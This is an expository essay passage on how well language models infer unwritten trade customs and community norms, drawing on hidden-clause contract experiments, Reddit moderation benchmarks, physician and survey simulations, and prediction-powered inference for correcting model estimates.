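Merchants may not want courts to enforce the informal allowances they make for one another. Bernstein found that some prefer a strict reading of the written contract once a dispute reaches a tribunal. A wholesaler who always lets good customers pay a week late may still want the right to demand payment on the due date from a customer who is going bankrupt.

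### Hiding a clause and asking readers to recover it

If models could work out what a trade's contracts usually provide, they might supply some of the evidence that courts lack. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued in *Generative Interpretation* (2024) that courts could use models to help read disputed contracts, and showed that models of the time could match judges' readings in decided cases. But a judge's decision is final even if it is not what the parties meant, and critics objected that nobody could check whether a model's reading was correct.

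In *Generative Gap Filling* (August 2026), Arbel and Hoffman tested whether readers could infer what the parties to a contract had agreed. They took a real contract, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and wrote a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the dispute and the rest of the contract and chose one of four answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. The hidden clause determined the correct answer.

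The first test used three contracts from American court files, involving a touring rapper and his agent, an injured worker and his lawyers, and a tea company and its bottle supplier. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, each run 20 times. Members of the public recovered the hidden term 55 percent of the time and lawyers about 59 percent, but with so few lawyers the difference was not statistically significant. The models averaged 88 percent, ranging from 70 percent for GLM 5.1 to 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

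A follow-up question checked whether readers had understood the details of the clause in addition to its general effect. About 26 percent of the human readers answered both questions correctly, compared with 54 percent of the models' attempts. Guessing would produce two correct answers about 6 percent of the time.

The researchers then varied what the models could read and repeated the test with 119 recent contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

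| Test | Models' correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three contracts, with one clause hidden | 88% |
| The same questions, with no contract | 68% |
| The same questions, with the deal's direction reversed | 60% |
| 119 recent contracts, with one clause hidden | 87% |
| Of these, clauses that followed the usual default | 93.6% |
| Of these, clauses that departed from it | 59.8% |

Given only the contract's title and the dispute, the models scored 68 percent, 43 points better than guessing. Providing the contract's text added another 20 points. This fits Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals. But the effect varied sharply by contract. Without the text, the models did no worse on the lawyers' fee and the bottles, but fell almost to the level of guessing on the rapper's deal.

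The results for the reversed contracts, in which a deal that favoured the buyer now favoured the seller, are harder to interpret. Arbel and Hoffman treat the 60 percent as the models' accuracy on deals with unusual terms, which suggests that the models often gave the usual answer despite the new text. But in *Contract MadLibs*, his summary of the study, Hoffman writes that the models changed their predictions to incorrect ones. If so, they were marked wrong for following the new text, because the answer key had not changed. The text affected the answers on either account, but it is unclear whether a wrong answer means that a model ignored the new text or followed it.

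The 119 contracts are better evidence because there are many more of them and the models could not have memorised most of them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished training in August 2025, and 112 of the contracts were filed later. On those 112, GPT-5.4 scored 91 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88 percent. The models may still have seen very similar contracts, since lawyers usually draft a contract by adapting an old one.

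### When the parties depart from the usual terms

For anyone interested in custom, the most important result is the difference between 93.6 and 59.8 percent. The models were very good at recovering a clause that gave the usual answer and much worse at recovering one that did not. All six models missed the same five contracts, and each of those clauses reversed a conventional default. One let a licensee pass its rights on to any third party without asking the licensor. (The models' shared errors are another reason not to count their votes as separate witnesses.)

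The two percentages and the overall score imply that about 22 of the 119 clauses departed from the default. A reader who always identified the default correctly and picked it would therefore have scored about 82 percent. The models' 87 percent is much less impressive against this majority baseline, because it closes only about 30 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

The models did learn something from the contracts, however. They got about 60 percent of those 22 clauses right, whereas a model that only recited standard terms would have scored close to zero.

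Another of Arbel and Hoffman's tests is less encouraging. They asked three models simple yes-or-no questions about who should win disputes over 145 contracts, first without the contract and then with it. For each model, they picked out the disputes that the other two had mostly got wrong without the contract. On these disputes, where general expectations pointed to the wrong answer, reading the contract raised accuracy from 26 to 49 percent, about what guessing would give.

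Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge a weakness in the comparison between usual and unusual clauses. After the main results were in, a language model labeled which clauses departed from the default, and even experts might disagree with its labels. The comparison may also be circular. A model may label a clause "unusual" because it would not have predicted it, and other models trained on similar text probably would not have predicted it either. The label would then partly measure what language models fail to predict, and the gap between the two scores would look larger than it is.

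The label also covers both legal defaults, which apply when a contract doesn't address an issue, and market defaults, which are what most firms do. A lawyer can look up a legal default, but Bernstein found that people within a trade dispute claims about what most firms do. To fix both problems, experienced lawyers in each field could label the clauses without seeing the models' answers, and researchers could count how often each term appears in comparable contracts.

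Results by type of contract, which do not depend on those labels, support the same conclusion. The models recovered 98 percent of the hidden clauses in promissory notes and 95 percent in credit agreements, which follow standard forms. They recovered 76 percent in employment agreements, 67 percent in registration rights agreements and 61 percent in indemnification agreements, where the parties negotiate more of the wording.

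### The tea company's bottles

Milo's Tea Company had agreed to buy all its plastic bottles from a manufacturer, CKS. Arbel and Hoffman invented a dispute over this contract, in which Milo's tells CKS that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. CKS makes the bottles and stores them for several months, but Milo's then refuses to take them. The question is whether Milo's has to pay.

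Readers could answer yes, because CKS had relied on the forecast, or yes, because it had held the bottles for so long. They could also answer no, because the parties had not agreed to use forecasts for planning stock, or no, because payment depended on signed purchase orders. The hidden clause allowed CKS to deliver and bill for stock that it had held for more than three months because of "a purchase order or forecast", so the correct answer was that Milo's had to pay because of the forecast.

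The correct answer was chosen by 37.5 percent of the lawyers, compared with 61.6 percent of the public. The models chose it in 84 of 120 attempts (70 percent). Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought that payment depended on signed purchase orders, and Hoffman reports that they described this in their comments as the industry default.

The lawyers may well have reported the industry's custom correctly and lost marks because these two companies had agreed to something else. In a real dispute, a proven custom that only signed orders count would support Milo's if the contract had no clause on this point, but the written clause in the actual contract would override it. The experiment's answer key contains the terms of one deal, so it can't show who knows the trade's customs best.

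The models also probably didn't work out the answer from the contract, since they did at least as well without it. The question itself may have helped them. It described a manufacturer that had made bottles because a customer said it would need them, and many people who know nothing about supply contracts would think it fair for the customer to pay. That could also explain why the public did better than the lawyers.

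The follow-up question asked what price CKS could charge. Under the hidden clause, CKS could choose between the current market price, $8,950, and the cost of materials plus storage, $6,400. The models had answered the first question correctly 84 times, but none of those correct answers was followed by a correct answer to this one. In 81 cases, the model chose $8,516, the price listed at the start of the contract, which was a sensible guess from the visible text.

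### From written clauses to unwritten customs

Arbel and Hoffman argue that a model's success at recovering hidden clauses is evidence about how well it can report customs that nobody wrote down, because the written and unwritten parts of a deal come from the same bargain. They admit that hidden clauses could be either harder or easier to guess than unwritten terms. Parties tend to write down what isn't obvious, which should make the clauses harder to guess, but a model has seen a great many examples of written clauses, which could make them easier.

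The second point seems more important for local customs. Contracts, like other writing, tend to omit what everyone in a trade takes for granted, so a model is trained on fewer examples of those terms. A written clause can also leave traces elsewhere in a contract. In the rapper's deal, the hidden clause gave the agent a commission even if the show did not take place, and a section the readers could see said that a cancellation did not affect the agent's right to commission. An unwritten custom may leave no such trace, and on Oahu the visible text even suggested the wrong answer.

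The sample also doesn't represent local markets well. Most small firms never file their contracts publicly. Contracts filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission come from companies that raise money from investors and can afford commercial lawyers. They are a good guide to how those companies write promissory notes, but not to how pavers on one island treat a price increase.

Multiple choice makes the task even easier, because the model only has to recognise the right answer. Someone new to the paving business would not know to offer "the supplier holds the old price for work already bid" as an option. They would ask what happens when the price of asphalt rises, and the model would have to produce the custom without being shown it.

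Arbel and Hoffman accept much of this. They warn that the method could give the wrong answer when the parties do not share the majority's way of speaking or doing business. Their examples include a carpeting firm new to Hawaii that did not know the local usage, and an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel that disagreed about whether his Passover engagement included a second Seder, the ritual meal. In such cases, they would use a model only if the parties had agreed to it in the contract. Their results support the narrower use of asking a model what standard commercial documents usually provide.

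### The critics and the reply

In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue that no experiment can show that a model's legal readings are correct, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". The hidden clauses partly answer this objection, since Arbel and Hoffman know exactly what the parties wrote. But where the parties left a real gap, there is no clause to check against, and deciding what the parties would have agreed to still requires judgement.

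The objection is weaker against tests of trade usage, because the law already treats a usage as a fact about what people in a trade do. Researchers can count, for example, how often suppliers hold their prices. The practical difficulty, which Bernstein and Saidov describe, is that hardly anyone has done this kind of counting.

Brandon Waldon and colleagues object that small changes in a prompt can change a model's judgements about language, so users can steer it towards the answer they want. Jonathan Choi, in a paper whose title calls off-the-shelf models "unreliable judges", likewise found that models' legal judgements depend heavily on the phrasing of the question, the choice of model and how the researcher turns the output into an answer.

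Arbel and Hoffman reply by reanalyzing Choi's figures, which cover five disputes from appeals courts and 2,000 rewordings of each. They calculate that GPT-4.1's verdict changed in at most 3 percent of the rewordings for two disputes, 2 to 9 percent for a third, and 28 to 52 percent for the other two. They also point out that people disagree as much as models do. On questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the average human answer, and the models' answers were 20 to 24 points from it.

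This reply is only partly convincing. If rewording changes the verdict nearly half the time, a lawyer can get either answer by trying a few versions, and two of the five disputes came close to that rate. Disagreement among people is also a weaker excuse for a model that reports a custom than for one that gives an opinion, because a report of custom is supposed to describe what others do. The models in Arbel and Hoffman's own study mostly agreed with one another, but the clause was easy, so their agreement is weak evidence of how they would behave in a close dispute.

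To prevent manipulation, Arbel and Hoffman want anyone who offers a model's answer in court to disclose the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, so that the other side can run its own query. They also propose "choice of model" clauses, in which the parties name a model before any dispute arises. Disclosure would be more useful if it covered every prompt the lawyer tried, since a prompt can look neutral even if it was the twentieth attempt. These safeguards make it possible to check how an answer was obtained, but they would not make it evidence of a trade usage, because a court would still need to know what firms in the trade do.

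### A direct test on trade usages

Neither Arbel and Hoffman's experiment nor Praštalo's discussion tests a model on independently proved usages. An easy first test could use decided cases. UNCITRAL's digest includes usages that tribunals accepted and others that they rejected, such as an alleged duty to test certain goods before delivery. But the judgments may be in the models' training data, and tribunals may have accepted some usages that don't exist in the trade. A sound test would need new evidence from the trade itself.

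Researchers could start with a small local trade, such as paving on Oahu, and compare invoices with the prices that suppliers had announced. They could also ask buyers and sellers separately what usually happens and whether a firm could insist on it. This would give them a list of customs and how many firms follow each one. They could then test a language model against the list. Its score on the customs that differ from general commercial practice would matter most.

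The tester should first ask the model an open question, such as "When a supplier raises the price of asphalt, what do pavers on Oahu usually pay for jobs they have already bid for?" The tester would then ask what share of suppliers follow the practice the model describes, and repeat both questions for pavers in California and for another building trade on Oahu. If the model describes price protection in all three cases, it has shown no knowledge of Oahu. A single small trade may not have the 47 or so distinctive customs needed to tell a fairly good model from one that guesses, so the test might have to cover several trades.

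The test also needs false customs that sound plausible, because the person asking about a custom in a lawsuit usually wants the answer to be yes. Suppose a model confirms 90 percent of the real customs and 60 percent of the invented ones. If half of the customs that litigants allege are real, a "yes" raises the probability that an alleged custom is real from 50 to only 60 percent. If the model confirmed just 10 percent of the invented ones, a "yes" would raise it to 90 percent.

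The hardest part would be getting records of traders' transactions. Praštalo suggests that traders might share this data if somebody guaranteed anonymity and confidentiality, and that an AI system could then look for repeated patterns in it. Such a system would measure a custom from what firms had done, rather than reproduce what people had written about it. Researchers could also check ordinary language models' answers against the same records, if developers had not already trained the models on them.

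## Professions and online communities: written rules and working practice

To test a model on a trade's customs, researchers need records of what firms do, and firms rarely release them. Online communities leave far more evidence. The discussion site Reddit is divided into a huge number of communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators remove comments they consider unacceptable. Many subreddits also publish rules, so researchers can compare a model's answer with both the written rules and the moderators' decisions.

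### Moderators' decisions as a benchmark

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, copied Reddit comments as people posted them and checked each one a day later. Reddit marks comments that moderators remove differently from those that users delete themselves, so the researchers could identify which comments moderators had removed and recover the text from their copies. Between May 2016 and March 2017, they collected 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits.

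A removal is evidence of an injunctive norm, but it records the moderators' disapproval, not necessarily the members'. For example, moderators of most of these subreddits removed comments that criticised moderators, which members may not have minded. A comment that stays up is even weaker evidence, because the moderators may never have seen it. And if everybody obeys a norm, there are no removals to count. Members of a subreddit may strongly disapprove of giving away the end of a television series, but the data won't show this until somebody does it.

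Some removals are bots' mistakes. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial, that had chosen to make their logs public. Bots took 44 percent of the actions. One bot removed a comment in which a user jokingly called himself a "europoor", because its racism filter included the word. Another matched the "tren" in "entrenched" to a ban on transgender topics.

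About one in seven actions belonged to a case in which moderators, human or automated, had made conflicting decisions. Most of these cases began with a bot's decision and ended with a human's. A benchmark should therefore use the final decision, as Alipour and colleagues did, and score disputed cases separately. When one human moderator overruled another, the one who made the later decision had served 51 days longer on average, which slightly supports trusting the final decision.

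### Norms of the whole site and of one subreddit

To separate shared norms from local ones, Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained 100 simple classifiers, each of which learned to predict removals in one subreddit. They then ran all 2.8 million removed comments through every classifier. In effect, they asked whether the moderators of a science forum would also have removed a comment from a basketball forum. After grouping subreddits whose classifiers agreed, they read samples of the comments and named the norms:

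- Eight norms applied nearly everywhere, including those against personal attacks and racist or homophobic abuse.
- Another 21 applied in certain groups of subreddits. Some of these groups removed comments that only said thank you.
- The last 15 came from single subreddits. On r/askscience, for instance, moderators removed high-school-level theories.

Many of these norms did not appear in any published rule. Moderators of r/AskReddit removed comments that cited Wikipedia to support an argument, although no written rule prohibited it. A newcomer or a model relying only on the written rules would have wrongly expected these comments to be allowed.

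The list of norms is less certain than its exact numbers make it look. The classifiers predicted how each subreddit would have treated other subreddits' comments, but they were only moderately accurate at predicting removals in their own subreddits. The three people who named the norms were outsiders and could not identify the offence in 32 of the 100 topics they examined. The site-wide norms are easy to believe, but some of the others, such as a supposed norm against "excessive hedging" across 43 subreddits, may well be artefacts of the method.

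### Giving a model the rules

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the descriptions and rules of 95 of these subreddits and asked it to judge removed and unremoved comments from each. In the median subreddit, it agreed with the moderators 64 percent of the time. It flagged 40 percent of the comments they had removed, and 83 percent of the comments it flagged had been removed. Its accuracy was 82 percent on r/movies but 38.5 percent on r/askscience, where it flagged only 11 percent of the removed comments. A version of GPT-3.5 released three months earlier had flagged 63 percent of the removed comments in the median subreddit with the same prompt.

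The 83 percent figure would be much lower in ordinary use. Kumar and colleagues aimed for samples in which moderators had removed half of the comments, but Reddit moderators remove only about 5 percent. With the same error rates, moderators would have removed only roughly 20 percent of the flagged comments.

*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection of removals to check how much the written rules help. Its score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of removals that a model catches with the share of its flags that are right.

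| | Average of 97 subreddits | r/fantasyfootball | r/Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT, given the name and the rules | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Small classifier trained on the subreddit's past removals | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Without the subreddit's name, ChatGPT scored 0.56, so the name helped. The rules added nothing on average. Kim and colleagues explain that most violations are things like abuse and spam, which ChatGPT already treats as unacceptable, and that nobody can infer the finer local criteria from the rules alone. The rules did help in the two subreddits shown here, whose standards are unusual, but left a large gap. For example, a rule of r/fantasyfootball bans threads about a member's own team, and the classifier had learned that in practice comments with phrases like "should I use" tend to be removed.

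The comparison may understate how much the rules help, because the question changed too. When given only the name, the model was asked whether moderators would delete the comment, which is a question about practice. When given the rules, it was asked whether they prohibited the comment.

The classifier's lead may also be slightly inflated. The removed comments in its data came from a ten-month period and the unremoved ones from only two of those months, so it could have learned to tell them apart partly by what was in the news. Some classifiers also learned crude rules. When Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", 16 of 60 trained classifiers flagged all of them. The comments' artificial wording may have contributed. But in about a third of the subreddits, moderators had removed more than 80 percent of the real comments in the data that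 contained the word, so a rule of flagging it may describe their practice fairly accurately.

### Newer models and local rules

The largest recent test is *PluRule*, by Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026). It contains 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits in nine languages. A moderator had explained each violation in a public reply, which let the researchers match it to a particular rule. They paired each violation with an acceptable comment from the same discussion, then gave a model the full list of rules and asked which, if any, each comment broke.

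GPT-5.2, which is no longer OpenAI's best model, scored at most 57.7 percent at identifying which subreddit rule, if any, a comment broke. Always answering "no rules broken" would score 50 percent, but that comparison understates the model's ability because the baseline never finds a violation. GPT-5.2 named the exact rule for 43 percent of the violations, whereas picking at random from seven rules and "no rules broken" would be right one time in eight. It also wrongly flagged 28 percent of the acceptable comments. Including the original post and the rest of the discussion raised its overall score by less than three points.

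| Type of rule | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civility | 69% |
| Self-promotion | 63% |
| Evidence for claims | 47% |
| Relevance | 44% |
| Low-effort comments | 43% |

Civility and self-promotion rules are the most widespread on Reddit, and Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models have learned universal standards better than local ones. The evidence for this is mixed. Across 27 types of rule, the correlation between a type's prevalence and a model's performance on it ranged from only 0.11 to 0.40, and it was statistically significant for just one model. Relevance rules are also common, but what counts as relevant differs from one subreddit to the next. Models may therefore have difficulty with a rule because it leaves much to local judgement, not because it is rare.

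One of their examples looks very much like majority substitution. In r/santamonica, a forum about the Californian city, people were arguing about the redevelopment of a hotel. One user told another, "You must work for Dell", and then insulted Dell. The subreddit has a rule against calling people paid shills just because they disagree, and the moderators applied it. GPT-5.2 was given this rule but chose "Respect other redditors" because of the insult, which would matter on any forum.

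Alipour and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini, on the simpler question of whether a comment should be kept or removed. They supplied the subreddit's description and rules but not the surrounding conversation. On a measure where guessing would score about 0.5, the best score was 0.61 for comments on which human moderators had not disagreed and about 0.51 for those on which they had. Part of the failure is probably unavoidable. Almost 40 percent of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had reviewed the whole thread, and the text of such a comment may not show whether they removed it. When moderators disagree, the accurate answer is that they disagree, but a test that accepts only "keep" or "remove" can't give credit for it.

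### Five minutes with a patient

Like online communities, professions have written rules, but they have far fewer public records of what their members do every day. Studies that compare models with practitioners seem scarce, and most rely on what practitioners say about themselves.

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) reused a 2017 survey of 137 primary-care physicians. In one of the survey's cases, a 50-year-old woman comes in with a minor illness. She smokes, is obese and has high blood pressure and poorly controlled diabetes. The physician has five minutes left for prevention and 13 services to choose from, all recommended in official guidance from the US Preventive Services Task Force. The physicians rated how likely they were to discuss each service. Seven models then answered the same questions, each playing 137 physicians with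 a similar mix of ages, experience and types of practice.

The results for advice on a healthy diet were:

| Source | Discuss diet in this visit? |
|---|---|
| Official guidance | Recommended |
| Physicians | 62 of 137 likely to |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 of 137 |
| o4-mini | 29 of 137 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 137 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 of 137 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 137 |

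These models brought up diet too rarely, even though the prompt told them to follow the guidelines of the day, which recommended discussing it. A model that simply recited the guidance would have erred the other way and brought up diet every time. A new doctor who asked DeepSeek-R1 to simulate colleagues would conclude that none of them talk about diet in a short visit, when 45 percent say they would.

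A model would produce this result if it gave the more likely answer for each simulated person, as in the example of the 100 booksellers. The rest of the survey fits that explanation. The models matched the physicians in 94 percent of comparisons where at least three quarters of the physicians agreed on whether to discuss a service, but in 21 percent where the physicians were more divided. The models' ratings also varied much less than the physicians' did.

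Avnat and colleagues conclude more specifically that models exaggerate physicians' neglect of advice about diet, exercise and weight. In the short visits, 38 percent of physicians gave such advice a high rating, compared with 9 percent of simulated ones. However, every service in that comparison had support from fewer than half of the physicians, so the result can't distinguish a bias against lifestyle advice from a general tendency to give the majority's answer. A better test would use lifestyle advice that 60 percent of physicians would give, because leaving it out would then show a bias against such advice.

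The survey is also only a partial guide to practice. It recorded what physicians said they would do with an imaginary patient, and some may talk about diet less often than they claim. If so, the models were closer to real practice than the table suggests.

### Guidelines, practice and other countries

Another medical study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), compared models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with physicians on decisions such as whether a patient needs treatment or can manage at home. Most of the models escalated care unnecessarily more often than the physicians did, and several recommended self-care much less. This caution could come from written medical advice, which often ends with a recommendation to see a doctor, or equally from developers training models to be cautious. Either way, someone who used these models to learn what doctors normally do would expect too much treatment.

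In the first medical study, the models departed from the guidelines further than the physicians did, so the two studies together do not support a general rule that models prefer guidelines to practice.

Outside medicine, the best comparison concerns opinions rather than working habits. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of particular companies and rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They compared its ratings with 6,075 real answers collected between 2002 and 2025. The individual answers had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them.

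The model's average answer was 57, close to the real average of 60. The spread of its answers within a quarter was 75 percent of the real spread, much better than in most simulations, but most of that came from the respondents' own earlier answers, which the researchers included in the prompt when they had them. For those respondents, the spread was 90 percent of the real one. For first-time respondents, it was 26 percent; the model had only facts about the executive and the company and whatever it found in a web search. Graham and colleagues report that an earlier simulation of professional economic forecasters, which also lacked each person's past answers, tended to produce forecasts that were bunched together too.

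Someone asking about a profession's habits rarely has individual members' earlier answers, so the 26 percent figure is the more relevant one. It suggests that a model will make a profession look more united than it is. How far this result applies beyond economic optimism, for example to how carefully software teams review each other's code, is unknown.

None of these studies shows whether models favour American practice over that of other countries. The finance survey is run from the United States and asks about the American economy. The survey of physicians used American guidance, so a model that assumed every doctor was American would have scored no worse on it. To test for this bias, researchers could describe the same patient to physicians in two countries whose official guidance differs, then ask the model about each country by name. They would need to survey practice in both, because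 a model could get the two guidelines right and still be wrong about what doctors in either country do.

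## Correcting the model with evidence from the community

A survey of what doctors do in two countries would show where a model is wrong about those doctors and provide the evidence to correct its answers. Most communities have no such survey, so it makes sense to try cheaper remedies first.

### Background and documents

The easiest remedy is to add background on the topic to the prompt. Someone asking about asphalt prices on Oahu could mention that pavers there can't pass higher material costs on to their government clients. A model might infer the custom of price protection from this, even though the prompt doesn't state it.

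There is little evidence on how well general background works for norms. *Evaluating Silicon Sampling* (Ma, 2025) tested the effect of adding background, but the background was personal. Ma had three models play 6,076 people from China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States and say how far they accepted facial recognition. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between −0.02 and 0.06 when they had only each person's demographic details. Adding "contextual information" raised this to between 0.37 and 0.45. That information covered how often the respondent used facial recognition and whether they found it useful and reliable, which is close to asking whether they accept it, and someone has to survey the members to get it. Ma also gives no results by country, so the gain may not include any better grasp of how the four differ.

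The next step is to give the model the community's own documents. In retrieval, a program splits the documents into passages, finds those closest to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The right passage can help a great deal. With the rule in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna recognised nearly all breaches of etiquette. But Reddit's written rules did not improve ChatGPT's average score, and moderators' past decisions were a much better guide.

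Records of decisions are probably better evidence of a community's norms than rulebooks. For a trade, these records include rulings on complaints, minutes of meetings and correspondence about disputes. Advice to newcomers may be even better, because it is one of the few places members write down what they normally leave unsaid.

Those tests gave the model the relevant text, but a working system has to find it. Some customs, such as the one on Oahu, don't appear in any contract a search would find. The prompt should therefore instruct the model to give the passage, its date and its author, and to indicate when the documents don't settle the question.

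### Members' answers and interviews

If the documents run out, researchers can ask people instead. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, without seeing those answers.

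| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details raised accuracy by about one point over giving everybody the same answer, and the interview raised it by ten. An earlier version of the study is often cited for an accuracy of 85 percent, for example in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026). That number is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. Always giving the most common answer would score 75 percent by the same calculation, using the figures in the table.

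The interviews helped partly because people had already answered some of the survey questions in them. By Park and colleagues' count, they stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it for another four in ten. Interview length mattered less, as accuracy was still 67.1 percent with a random 80 percent of each transcript removed. This suggests that a much shorter interview might be enough, although random excerpts from a long interview are not the same as a short one.

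Combining interviews with survey answers also made the simulated sample more like the real one. The spread of answers rose from 70 to 87 percent of the true spread, and the average correlation between pairs of answers fell from 0.36 to 0.21, closer to the 0.12 among real people. But it didn't improve predictions in five economic games played for real money, where predicting that everyone would make the average choice did about as well as any simulation. This is a reason for caution in using interviews to study descriptive norms, because they record what people say about themselves, and some of what people do depends on incentives they may not mention.

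*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) is more sceptical about rich profiles. Across 133 questions from one collection of studies, the model's predictions correlated with the average human answer (0.77) but did not reliably predict how a person would differ from that average, a failing the paper calls a lack of individual fidelity. Park and colleagues checked for the same problem. Their simulations with interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person 73 percent of the time and with a simulation of no one in particular 64 percent of the time. With demographic details alone, simulations agreed with the real person 61 percent of the time and with the generic simulation 75 percent of the time. So it seems that a model can predict how a person differs from the average when it has two hours of that person's own words, but often can't with a thinner profile.

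Matching individuals is useful here only as a way to learn the community's norms. The American interviews covered people's life stories and their views on society. An interviewer with two hours of a bookseller's time should spend much of it asking what other booksellers do and what they would object to.

### Predicting answers from other answers

Ku and colleagues tried a version of this in Taiwan, using survey answers instead of interviews. Three open models received each respondent's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey and predicted the answers to 14 others. The best, Qwen3.5, got 52.1 percent right. A random forest, an ordinary statistical model trained on about 960 other respondents, got 58.3 percent. Always giving the most common answer was right 46.6 percent of the time.

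The researchers point out that the language model reached about 90 percent of the statistical model's accuracy with no training on Taiwanese respondents. Its improvement over always guessing the most common answer was about 47 percent of the statistical model's improvement. The language model also had help from its prompt, which included the percentage of the population who chose each answer. Those percentages don't exist for a community that has never been surveyed.

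The weakest result was on Taiwan's most distinctive political question, whether it should move towards independence or unification with China. On an 11-point scale, the language models averaged 23 percent and the random forest 56 percent. The random forest's high score on such a long scale suggests that many respondents chose the same few points, and the prompt had shown the language models how the answers were distributed. Caution instilled by the developers may partly explain the language models' low scores, but removing their tendency to refuse raised one model's score on this question and lowered another's.

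*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates how much data an ordinary statistical model needs to predict as well as a language model. The statistical model needed data from about 20 people to match the language model on Americans' hourly wages, and about 600 on whether they owned their home. Home ownership varies with age and income in ways that people often write about. The customs of a small trade are more likely to be near the low end of this range, in which case a few dozen local interviews would contain more information than the language model does.

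### Training on a pilot survey

Researchers who can interview a few dozen members can also train a model on the answers. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the answers of a pilot group, 74 of the 1,466 South Koreans who had judged 36 true and false claims about COVID-19 in 2020. They then used the model to simulate the other 1,392.

The simulation's score measured how well it reproduced the links between each of 12 traits, such as age and scepticism, and people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The trained model scored 0.85 out of 1, but the same model scored 0.80 without any pilot data when it answered one question at a time, and the margins of error overlap. Training clearly helped the model match the spread of scores across people, with a distance from the real distribution of 0.17, against 0.48 for that untrained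 version.

Whether training worked depended on how the model gave its answer. The successful version had an extra component that picked one of the permitted answers. A version that wrote its answer as text, trained on data from the same 74 people, scored only 0.60 on the links and 0.63 on the distance. A community that gives its answers to a developer can't easily tell which version it will get.

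The score for the links also varied by group: 0.89 for men, 0.77 for women, 0.69 for people over 54 and 0.40 for conservatives. The test included only 215 conservatives, so their score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.65, and Choi and colleagues call the gaps suggestive. If the pilot had the same mix as everyone else, it contained about 11 conservatives, which is very little to learn from. A pilot meant to represent a community should include extra members of its smaller groups.

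Training on larger surveys has a different limit, since it works best on questions similar to those in the training data. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model trained on European surveys. On unseen questions from the survey families used in training, its error was 19 percent lower than if every group had been given the national figure. On new questions outside those families, it did worse than Claude Opus 5.5 with just a few examples in the prompt, with an error of 0.047 compared with 0.033.

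### Correcting the estimate instead of the model

Statisticians have long combined a rough prediction for everyone with accurate measurements of a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to any machine-learning model, however biased. The method needs a large set of profiles of real members and a small survey. The model predicts an answer for every profile and for every person surveyed, and then

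estimate = average prediction over the profiles + average of (*y* − *f*) over the survey

where *y* is a surveyed member's real answer and *f* is the model's prediction for that member.

Suppose a model predicts 70 percent approval of some practice across 10,000 profiles. Among 100 surveyed members, it predicts 68 percent, but only 55 percent approve. The model overestimates approval by 13 points in the surveyed group, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 13 = 57 percent.

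The same sum can be written as 55 + (70 − 68). The survey found 55 percent approval, and the model adds 2 points because it predicts slightly lower approval among the people surveyed than among members in general. Only the difference between its predictions matters, so if they had been 90 and 88 percent, the answer would still be 57. If the model overstates everyone's approval by the same amount, perhaps because it reflects the majority's norm, the error doesn't affect the estimate.

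The standard error is

√(variance of (*y* − *f*)/*n* + variance of *f*/*N*)

with *n* people in the survey and *N* profiles. With 10,000 profiles, the second term hardly matters. If the variance of the differences is 0.16, the standard error is √(0.16/100), or 4 points. For the survey alone, the variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 and the standard error is about 5 points. The correction makes 100 interviews worth 0.2475/0.16 × 100, or about 155.

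That example is generous to the model. If its predictions are simply yes or no, a variance of 0.16 means that it is right about 82 percent of individual members. Lower accuracy changes the result quickly:

| Members predicted correctly | Plain formula: 100 interviews are worth | Tuned formula: 100 interviews are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 298 | 310 |
| 82% | 155 | 176 |
| 75% | 106 | 133 |
| 70% | 87 | 118 |
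| 60% | 65 | 103 |

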